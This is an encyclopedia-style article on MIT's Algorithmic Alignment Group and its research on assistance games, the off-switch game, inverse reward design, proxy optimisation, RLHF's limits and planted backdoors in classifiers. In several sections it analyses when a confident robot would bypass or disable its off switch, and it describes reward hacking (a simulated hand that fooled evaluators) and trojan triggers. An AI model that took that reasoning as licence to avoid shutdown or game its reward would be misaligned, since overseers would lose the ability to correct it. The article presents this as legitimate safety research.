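# The MIT Algorithmic Alignment Group under Dylan Hadfield-Menell

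## The group's origins, its people and the assistance game

The Algorithmic Alignment Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studies alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals of the people they work for. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, has led it since he joined the faculty in 2021. The group is part of the Embodied Intelligence Group at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), and lists its topics as value learning, incentives, recommendation, debugging and policy. Much of this work starts from the observation that people seldom manage to write down everything they want, so a machine that faithfully optimises what they did write down can still harm them.

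### From Berkeley to MIT

Before he taught at MIT, Hadfield-Menell earned a bachelor's and a master's degree there and a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, according to *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, the MIT School of Engineering's notice of his appointment. His advisers at Berkeley were Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; Anca Dragan, who works on human-robot interaction; and Pieter Abbeel. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research centre, supported his work there.

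In his dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) borrows the economic term "principal" for the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. Designers cannot give a system the principal's real wishes, so they specify a proxy objective instead. He compares the designer to a programmer who writes C code and leaves the machine code to a compiler. The designer writes down a goal and leaves the behaviour to an optimiser, which pursues the goal as written. A recommender system that promotes addictive or extremist material because it maximises engagement is meeting its objective, and a more capable one would do more damage. Hadfield-Menell proposes building systems that stay uncertain about what the principal wants, and studying them as games between a person and a machine.

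MIT hired Hadfield-Menell as an assistant professor from July 2021, and he now gives his rank as associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science. In his dissertation, he thanks the US National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, among others, for funding. In 2022 he became an Early Career Fellow of AI2050, a programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. His project, according to AI2050's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, is to build systems that manage uncertainty about rewards. The grant paid for graduate students and large-scale computing, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Humility by Design* (2025).

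Hadfield-Menell has been described as co-founder and chief scientist of Preamble, an AI security firm that started in 2021, but this is unconfirmed, as is an advisory role at the chatbot company Character.AI. His MIT page mentions no company roles. Preamble's *About Us* page lists Jeremy McHugh as founder and chief executive and Jonathan Cefalu as co-founder, and does not mention Hadfield-Menell.

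The Algorithmic Alignment Group's publication list, *Research*, gives a fair idea of who has worked on what. Stephen Casper, who appears on more of the papers than any other student, looks for hidden faults in trained models and writes about audits and AI policy. Andreas Haupt has studied recommender systems whose users change their behaviour to steer them, and has worked with Phillip Christoffersen on contracts between learning agents. Rui-Jie Yew writes on law, including copyright and the disclosure of harms. Stewart Slocum works on training language models in ways that preserve the variety of human preferences. Ariba Khan studies whether tests of a model's cultural values give stable results, and Rachel Ma works on inferring goals from conversation. Many of the papers have co-authors from outside the group. Haupt wrote two 2023 papers on equilibria in games with researchers elsewhere and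 without Hadfield-Menell.

Casper has since left the group. A 2025 event page, *Speakers and Panelists*, still listed him as a doctoral candidate there. The Harvard Kennedy School now lists him as an assistant professor of public policy, with a doctorate from MIT and a past research residency at the UK AI Security Institute. He also mentors for MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established researchers. MATS's *Stephen Casper (Cas)* lists his areas as robustness and safeguards, alignment training, and governance.

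### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell published the group's central model in the 2016 paper "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (CIRL), before the group existed. CIRL is the original and simplest form of what researchers now call an assistance game.

The game has two players, a human H and a robot R, and a set of possible world states. In each state s, H chooses an action a^H and R chooses an action a^R, and the two actions together determine how likely each next state is. Both players then receive the same reward, r(s, a^H, a^R; θ), where θ represents what the human wants. H knows θ from the start. R starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values and never observes the reward directly. Each player tries to maximise the expected total reward over time.

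So the players cannot have conflicting goals, and all the difficulty comes from the difference in what they know. R has to treat H's actions as evidence about θ. The game is close to a partially observed Markov decision process, a standard model in planning theory for acting when part of the state is hidden. The dissertation adapts the standard algorithms for such problems to the game.

The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a reward function that would explain someone's recorded behaviour. Hadfield-Menell explained on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that a robot that naively optimised the reward it inferred from a person's morning routine would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, the robot makes the coffee while the person washes. That problem needs only a small fix, but a more serious one is that inverse reinforcement learning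 models the person as unaware of being watched.

### Why a person may do better to teach

A person who knows the robot is learning can choose actions for the information they give it. The 2016 paper illustrates this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to H and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and R treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. H goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. R then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

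Suppose θ is 0.49, so that H very slightly prefers staples. If H maximises only the immediate reward, it makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes H is acting this way concludes only that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to H. If H instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. H gives up 0.02 from its own choice and gains 4.1 from the robot's. The same calculation shows that H should make one of each whenever θ lies between about 0.45 and 0.55, although this maximises the immediate reward only when θ is exactly 0.5.

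*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states the limit more generally. Suppose a person either wants only coffee or likes coffee and tea equally, and R considers the two goals equally likely. The first goal has one best action, and the second has two. R sees the person take coffee. If the person picks at random among the best actions, the probability of taking coffee was one under the first goal and one half under the second, so R's belief in "coffee only" rises only to two thirds. This limit holds even if the person is perfectly rational. Whenever the best actions for the true goal are also best for another goal, one observation cannot rule out the other goal. A person who acts to teach R can avoid this limit. If people who like both drinks deliberately take tea, R can infer from a choice of coffee that the person wants only coffee.

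But that works only if R knows the convention. The dissertation illustrates this with the "assistive bandit", a game in which R pulls the levers of a set of slot machines for an H who is still learning which one pays best. If H uses actions purely as a code for what H has learned, the pair can learn as fast as is theoretically possible, but they can do arbitrarily badly if R decodes those actions differently. Real people also have limited capacity to say what they want, as Hadfield-Menell conceded on AXRP, and designers can't choose the human's strategy. The case for teaching is therefore mathematically sound, but it makes the robot depend on a good model of how people teach.

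### The off-switch game

The best-known use of the framework concerns whether a machine would let people turn it off. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question to a single decision. R is considering an action worth U to H but does not know U. It can act at once and bypass H, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the plan and wait for H to either allow it or switch R off.

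Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and H makes the wrong decision with probability e.

| R's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to an H who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to an H who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

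Deferring to a reliable human is worth three times as much as acting, because the human blocks the action only when it is bad. Deferring to an unreliable human beats acting only while e is below 0.4. In general, if the action is good with probability p, acting yields 10(2p − 1) and deferring yields 10(p − e), so deferring is better exactly when e is less than 1 − p. R should therefore go ahead without asking once H's judgement is more error-prone than R's own best guess.

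The paper's first theorem shows that, for any distribution of U, deferring is never worse than R's other options if H is rational and so permits the action exactly when U is not negative. Deferring is strictly better whenever R assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. This holds even when R is very confident, though the advantage shrinks as its confidence grows.

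The result depends on two conditions. The first is that H's choice depends on U. If H pressed the switch at random, deferring would give a weighted average of the payoffs from acting and from switching off, which cannot exceed the better of the two. (At e = 0.5 the table gives 1, halfway between 2 and 0.) The second is that R is uncertain about U. An R that is sure the action is worth +10 gets 10(1 − e) by deferring, which is less than 10 for any error rate above zero. The paper's point is that an uncertain robot can still gain by deferring to a human who makes a good deal of errors. AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview with Hadfield-Menell, introduces the result as if the only solution were to convince the AI that the human never errs, but that is true only of a robot that is already certain.

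How much error depends on its kind. A fixed e is crude, since people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the paper instead has H permit the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less rational human. If R's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over R's best alternative is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

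Here π′(U) is how steeply H's probability of permitting the action rises with its value, a rough measure of H's rationality, and C is the event that H overrules R's best guess. The first term is what R gains from H's knowledge, and it grows with R's uncertainty. The second is what R would lose if H overruled it at random. The paper's example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be better not to give the toddler an off switch.

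The paper also shows that designers should not make their robots as uncertain as possible. In a numerical study where R serves customers with varying tastes, R produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. Even in this model, which is the most favorable to oversight, uncertainty beyond that point makes R more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss is steeper when R has more actions to choose among.

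Others have since loosened the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the normal distribution and the particular error curve unrealistic. It works out R's choice for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and finds that five summary statistics determine that choice. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), H sends R information about H's preferences and R estimates the rest. The paper confirms that, with an imperfectly rational human, R will keep its off switch only if R is uncertain. Nobody has shown that uncertainty is sufficient in that model.

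### What the critics say

All these results assume that R's beliefs are reasonable to begin with, an assumption Carey (2017) challenged in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A robot that learns values follows a shutdown command because, under its model, the command carries information about which actions are good. If the programmers have made a mistake in the reward function that the robot is trying to fill in, the command may carry no such information, and Carey constructs cases in which the incentive to obey disappears. As the table above illustrates, a robot whose faulty model puts p at 0.99, when the true value is 0.6, will override any human it believes errs more than 1% of the time. Carey would prefer systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module, but admits that the simple ways of building such guarantees into a value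 learner have their own problems.

This seems the most damaging objection, since an off switch matters most when the programmers have made a mistake. The original paper had listed model misspecification as future work. It had also noted a related gap. H's decision is R's only source of information in the game, and an R with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and decide for itself.

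Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, assumes the robot has a sound model and identifies two ways deference can still fail. The first theorem is closely analogous to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. Good's proof requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that AI agents will meet either condition. Designers may well want agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or that do not assign exact probabilities to things they know little about, and both kinds of agent sometimes rationally refuse information. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, and an agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly will face some situations in which it does best to refuse free information.

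Neth's second argument doesn't depend on an unusual decision theory. Suppose R can book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if R always hears the answer correctly. But if the channel between them is noisy, R sometimes hears a yes as a no, or a no as a yes. Each percentage point of error lowers the value of asking by 0.41. Asking is only 0.5 better to begin with, so an error rate of one in eighty makes it worse than booking outright.

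If R's beliefs are accurate, Alice loses almost nothing when R skips the question. This behavior becomes dangerous in combination with Carey's point, because a confident robot with a bad model will skip the question for the same reason, and Alice may then lose a lot.

A third criticism concerns what the human can see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a robot and a human who may each know things the other does not. In optimal play, the robot sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. A human who reasons flawlessly but lacks information can still press the switch at the wrong moment, which looks much like error from the robot's side. This result is awkward because people worry about shutdown mainly for systems that know far more than their overseers.

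Hadfield-Menell's closest thing to a reply predates Neth's paper and concedes much of the criticism. On AXRP, he called assistance games first and foremost an analytical tool. He said that building current AI systems as solutions to one would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because present methods of Bayesian inference cannot track the kinds of uncertainty that would matter in a dangerous system. In his dissertation he also partly agrees with Carey, drawing on a 2017 paper by Smitha Milli with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell. "Should Robots Be Obedient?" found that a robot can improve on its human's own decisions only if it sometimes disobeys orders, but that it may keep making mistakes indefinitely if its model omits something the person cares about. His AI2050 project tries to let a system revise the range of reward functions it considers possible, which it would need to do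 to correct such an omission.

Another approach changes what the human communicates. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game in which every act comes with a shutdown instruction. H sends the instruction alongside H's preferences, so R does not have to infer from H's disapproval that it should stop. The paper also requires preferences about outcomes to be independent of preferences about the instruction. This is closer to what Carey asked for, although R still has to receive the message and read it correctly.

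### More people, and goals that nobody listed

CIRL has one human with one fixed goal. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that the real situation involves many people, with rewards that change over time. In games with several principals, the robot must weigh people's interests against one another as well as learn them.

"Open-Universe Assistance Games" (2025), by Ma, Jingyi Qu, Andreea Bobu and Hadfield-Menell, drops the fixed list of possible goals. CIRL requires someone to specify in advance every value that θ might take, which is feasible when the choice is between paperclips and staples but not when a person is chatting with an assistant. The group's method for such conversations, GOOD (Goals from Open-Ended Dialogue), has a system list goals the user might plausibly have, rank them by likelihood, ask clarifying questions, and act only once its uncertainty has fallen. Schmidt Sciences reports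 that people in the team's experiments rarely arrived with a finished plan and often changed their minds once they learned what the system could do. This is a problem for the original theory, in which H knows θ from the first move. Schmidt Sciences is a funder, and its summary gives no error rates, so it is little guide to how often the method still settles on the wrong goal.

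## How incomplete objectives fail, and what human feedback can repair

Most designers write a reward function, test it in the situations they can think of, and deploy the result, rather than setting up an assistance game. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants rather than as the definition of it.

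### The written reward as evidence

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function assigns it an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into lava. But in a world without lava, a reward function that penalises lava produces the same behaviour as one that ignores it. So if the robot knows which terrain Alice had in mind, her choice of the simpler function is no evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

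Let w* be the weights of the true reward, w̃ the weights Alice wrote down, and M̃ the environment she designed for. The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that work well in that environment:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*ᵀφ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃)])

Here ξ is a path the robot might take, φ(ξ) lists the path's features (how much grass it crosses, for example), π describes how a robot optimising w̃ behaves, and β measures how good a designer Alice is. The expectation is the true reward such a robot would earn in M̃. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over w*. No path in M̃ crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero and the robot's belief about it does not change.

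An exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written. One of the paper's two approximations uses only a sample of those rewards. The other treats the behaviour the written reward produces as if it were β expert demonstrations, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

The "Lavaland" test used grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector and instead received 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The robot sampled rewards from its posterior distribution and planned for the least favourable ones. It entered lava less often than a robot that optimised the reward as written. It also coped better when two sensors whose readings had matched in training began to differ. Every method did worse when the reward was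 defined on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the written rewards themselves, so Lavaland tests the inference but not the assumption about how people design rewards. They also point out that a robot planning for the worst case will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. Carey found the same weakness in assistance games. The original version considers only rewards that are linear in the features, but *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops that restriction and requires only that Bayesian inference over the candidates be feasible.

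### How much harm an omission can do

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked what happens when a robot simply optimises an incomplete objective. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that a human cares about. The human's utility rises with each attribute, and each attribute has a minimum value. Because resources are limited, a cost function that also rises with each attribute must stay below a fixed level. The human gives the robot a proxy objective that includes fewer than L attributes, and the robot moves the world towards the feasible state that scores highest on it.

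If the process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. Otherwise the robot could still give up a little of that attribute and use the freed resources for something the proxy counts. This need not be a disaster, since the gains might outweigh the losses. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which they do not. Pick any level of utility, however low. Optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to that level or below it if two conditions hold:

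- For every utility level, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach that level is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. How low depends on the proxy and on the utility level chosen.

Compactness is also necessary, because without it a robot can optimise some incomplete proxy to the limit without permanently reducing utility.

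The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy rewards only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Utility |
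|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first half of the optimization, raising the proxy also raises utility. The last step raises the proxy by about 1% but lowers utility by nearly 2 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this reversal by each attribute's sensitivity, the utility it adds per unit of resource it uses. Here an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two about 0.07, so trading diversity for revenue raises utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and every trade after that lowers utility.

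### Three remedies and their price

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that the proxy leaves out. Any gain on a suitably built proxy is then a real gain. But the robot must somehow hold steady many attributes that nobody has listed, and it may achieve very little. In the recommender example it achieves nothing, because keeping diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no resources to raise revenue or engagement above 1.

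In 2019, Alexander Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, a practical attempt at this remedy. The method penalises actions that change the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, so designers do not have to list everything worth protecting.

Alternatively, the human can check the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This helps only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an attribute missing from the proxy only to gain more of one that the proxy includes. If the robot may destroy things for a negligible gain, the safest policy is to switch it off at once. With an efficient robot, the human's utility rises if the proxy always includes the attributes that currently affect utility most and the robot changes the world only slightly between checks. The robot must also not interfere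 with the human's ability to change the proxy, which brings back the off-switch problem.

Combining the two remedies works best in theory. If each new proxy covers the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else fixed, the process converges to the best feasible state. This requires the conditions for each separate remedy, plus some regularity in the utility and cost functions.

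In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth doubts that anyone could do this. Choosing the right proxy at each step requires measuring every attribute and its sensitivity, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when things seem to be getting worse, which requires knowing only whether utility is rising or falling.

### How general is the theorem?

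Neth has two main objections to the theorem itself. First, the theorem shows that optimisation would be harmful if some floor were low enough, but the floor may not be that low. For example, a recommender that starts at (3, 3, 3, 3) raises utility from 12 to 14.1. Second, the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit, but proxies can plainly fail even when utility has one. Neth suggests a different condition, that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every state in which it hits the floor is worse than today's. If this holds, optimising the proxy must end worse than doing nothing. This seems a better account of why proxies fail, because it requires only that the world already contain something valuable that the proxy leaves out.

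*vojtakovarik's shortform*, on LessWrong, objects to the cost function instead. If cost rises with every attribute, no change can both make everyone better off and save resources, but two neighbours do both when they decide not to burn down each other's houses. On this view, the disaster follows almost directly from the assumption about cost. A commenter replied that better outcomes probably do cost more in most cases that matter, but that the cost grows slowly enough to leave plenty of room for mutual gains. The model does allow mutual gains while resources are idle, so the objection is strongest for a world that has reached its resource limits by using resources badly.

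Neth also notes that the model covers only proxies that omit attributes. A proxy might instead include every attribute but weigh them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, using proxies that rise with every attribute the human cares about, in a world whose feasible states are bounded. Such a proxy can drive utility down to a given level exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling, has utility that low. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction but sacrifices satisfaction completely.

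For the recommender, the worst point on the frontier is 10 for one attribute and zero for the rest, with a utility of 10. So a proxy that mentions all four attributes can do more damage than the one that mentions two. A proxy can lead to the worst of all feasible states only if the set of feasible states has an unusual shape. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies of this kind exist, but leave open how often training would produce one.

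### Learning the objective from people

People can often recognise what they want even when they cannot write it down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and further training makes the system score well on the reward model. The reward model is still a proxy objective, but nobody has to write it by hand.

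By 2023 RLHF was the main way of fine-tuning chatbots such as GPT-4 and Claude. Casper, Davies and colleagues surveyed its known problems in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They called a problem tractable if better RLHF could address it, and fundamental if a full solution would need a method that was no longer RLHF, though they admitted that the boundary is not sharp. In the table, "policy" means the system being trained.

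| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6, including careless, biased or malicious evaluators | 4, including tasks too hard for people to judge, and outputs that mislead them |
| Reward model | 1: evaluating it is difficult and expensive | 4, including reward hacking, and one reward function for a diverse society |
| Policy | 4, including jailbreaks and loss of diversity | 2: failure in new situations, and incentives to seek power |
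| Training both together | 2, including errors that build up over time | none |

In one case from the survey, researchers used RLHF to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the viewer instead, because evaluators watching a flat image could not distinguish this from grasping. In another study, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

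Reward hacking, in which a system exploits errors in its reward, has persisted as the survey predicted. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that training harder against a reward model first improves results and then worsens them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that their "ground truth" was a reward model standing in for people. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reproduces the pattern in a calculation with five possible outputs. If the proxy reward is too high for rare, poor outputs, true reward climbs to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. If it is too high for an output that is already common, true reward falls from the start. In that case, Neth's advice to stop when results get worse prevents further harm but gains nothing.

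Not every scoring error leads to hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes bad outputs that score higher than the best one, which encourage hacking, from bad outputs with middling scores. If the system already produces the middling ones often, training can stall around them and take longer.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give reasons to expect the problem to get worse. They acknowledge that most reported reward hacking has been harmless, but prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, even if it learned the objective from human feedback. Preventing this through the objective alone would require an impractical amount of information from the designer. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right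 amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

### Pooling people who want different things

The survey lists it as a fundamental problem that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when it is trained on diverse people's judgements. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects those judgements but is missing from the model's input, such as who the evaluator was, what mood they were in, or which instructions they were following.

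Suppose a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and 80% of its users come from high-income families. Compared with saying nothing, information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, is worth −1 to those users and +20 to everyone else, for an average of 3.2. But users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons. Because comparisons record only which answer someone preferred, and not by how much, a chatbot trained on them learns to leave the information out.

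Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option wins a comparison with another one. With more than two options, this ranking can differ from simple majority rule. Suppose 60% of evaluators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average is 0.7. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most evaluators put A first.

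The 60% majority could make A win by falsely ranking the answers A, C, B, which would lower B's average to 0.4. Even with honest evaluators, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover average utility, no matter how many comparisons it has. But if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, the ranking is generally correct. Giving less weight to extreme preferences can also be an advantage when the people who hold them want something dangerous.

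Users of recommender systems have a similar reason to misrepresent themselves. "Recommending to Strategic Users" (2023), by Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, concerns people who choose what to click partly to influence what they will see next, which makes their clicks poor evidence of what they like now. In 2022, Curmei, Haupt, Recht and Hadfield-Menell had drawn on psychology to propose models of how preferences change.

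Distributional preference learning makes such disagreement visible. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score, and the range is wide where hidden context matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which some evaluators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model labels to distinguish the two. In one version of the method, the text itself explained 0.89 of the variation for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

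They then gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. A standard model trained on the combined data rated the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The other version of the distributional model did worse at first, at 32.1%. Its rate fell to 13.4% only when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, which also made it two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model. So the improvement comes from caution, which the distribution makes possible. Caution helps with jailbreaks but doesn't solve every problem. With the Pell Grant numbers above, judging each option by its worst case would still lead to silence.

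### Keeping minority answers

Even with a perfect reward model, the final stage of training would also exaggerate majority preferences. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) trace this to the KL penalty, a term that keeps the trained model from drifting too far from the original. If a fraction p of people prefer an answer, the trained model produces it with probability proportional to p^(1/β) times the original model's probability, where β is the strength of the penalty, usually between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, an 80–20 split becomes (0.8/0.2)¹⁰, or about a million to one.

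The penalty keeps the model close to the original and keeps its answers varied. Slocum and colleagues weight these two effects separately. The exponent becomes 1/α, where α is the weight on variety, and at α = 1 the model reproduces the 80–20 split, apart from any bias in the original model. They tested this on a small open model, Mistral-7B. When asked for stories about a doctor, the model with standard training kept reusing the same name. Raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to get variety, soon produced non-words, while their method gave varied stories with much less loss of quality. The model trained with their method also solved more hard mathematics problems when given several attempts, and its confidence was more accurate.

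The survey had classed loss of diversity as tractable, and this result supports that classification. The method worked best between standard training and full proportionality (α = 1), perhaps because much of the disagreement in the training data is noise, which a majority vote helps to remove. Variety is also not always desirable. Casper and colleagues point out that an assistant that is 90% sure of an answer should always say "probably", instead of saying "yes" nine times out of ten.

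Checking whether a model represents different groups is itself difficult. In "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that tests of cultural alignment are unreliable, so a good score is weak evidence that a model shares a culture's values.

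## Testing models from the inside and removing harmful abilities

Training can leave a model with faults and abilities that nobody intended and that ordinary tests miss, whatever objective developers choose. Members of the group have looked for these in the model's latent activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Interpretability research tries to make such internals understandable to people. The group judges interpretability tools by whether they help people find faults they did not already know about.

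In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works, mostly on the inner workings of networks, and named the lack of benchmarks as one of the field's main problems. Casper made the complaint more sharply in a 2023 series of posts, "The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence". He wanted researchers to judge tools as an engineer would, by whether they help diagnose and repair a network, not by whether their explanations look plausible.

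### Planted faults

Tools for finding a neural network's faults are hard to test because nobody has a list of the faults the network has. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore planted known faults, called trojans or backdoors, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. A trojan makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. They put 12 trojans into a classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. Four triggers were small patches pasted into the picture, four were visual styles such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects. For example, the network learned to label photographs containing a fork as cicadas. The patches and styles worked at least 82% of the time and the objects between 31% and 43%, while accuracy on normal pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

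Much interpretability work uses saliency tools, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the network's answer. These tools only work on pictures that someone already has. Even when the researchers supplied pictures containing the patches, most of the 16 tools they tried struggled to locate them better than a simple edge detector did.

Feature synthesis tools instead construct images that make a model give a chosen answer, so they need no examples of the fault. The main experiment compared nine of them, two of which were new. A thousand people took part, 100 for each tool and 100 for all nine combined. For each trojan, they looked at the images produced and picked the trigger from eight options. With the best single tool, people picked correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger guessed at random, about 42%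 recognised it. No tool worked for the style triggers. Combining all nine gave the best results, though not by a statistically significant margin.

The most successful tools came from research on attacks. "Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools" (2022), by Casper, Max Nadeau, Hadfield-Menell and Gabriel Kreiman, used an image generator to produce patches that fool a classifier and that people can interpret. "Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks" (2022), by Casper, Kaivalya Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, searched for natural pictures that fool a classifier when pasted into another picture. Natural pictures are easier to describe than synthetic patterns, so the classifier's fault is easier to name.

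Casper then opened the test to other researchers through a contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one team beat the 49% record. Entrants could also try to identify four more object triggers that the organisers had kept secret. Of five entries, two named all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two named three, and one named only the spoon.

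That is an advance, but both perfect entries compared the faulty network with a clean one, which a developer looking for an accidental fault would not have. Casper and colleagues had also warned that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because networks learn them as unusually strong associations. The entries still did not identify the style triggers.

### Deciding what counts as harm

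Unless a fault was planted, evaluators of a language model often have to decide what counts as a fault before they can search for one. In "Explore, Establish, Exploit" (2023), Casper, Lin, Kwon, Culp and Hadfield-Menell argued that evaluators should first explore what the model produces, then establish with human help what would be harmful in it, instead of starting with a ready-made definition of bad output. Red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make the model behave badly, should begin only after these two steps.

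The project's CommonClaim dataset illustrates the middle step. The Algorithmic Alignment Group describes it as 20,000 statements that people labelled as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The "neither" label keeps obscure or debatable statements from being counted as false. In "Cognitive Dissonance" (2023), Liu, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Andreas asked why a model's outputs can disagree with what its latent activations indicate about a statement's truth.

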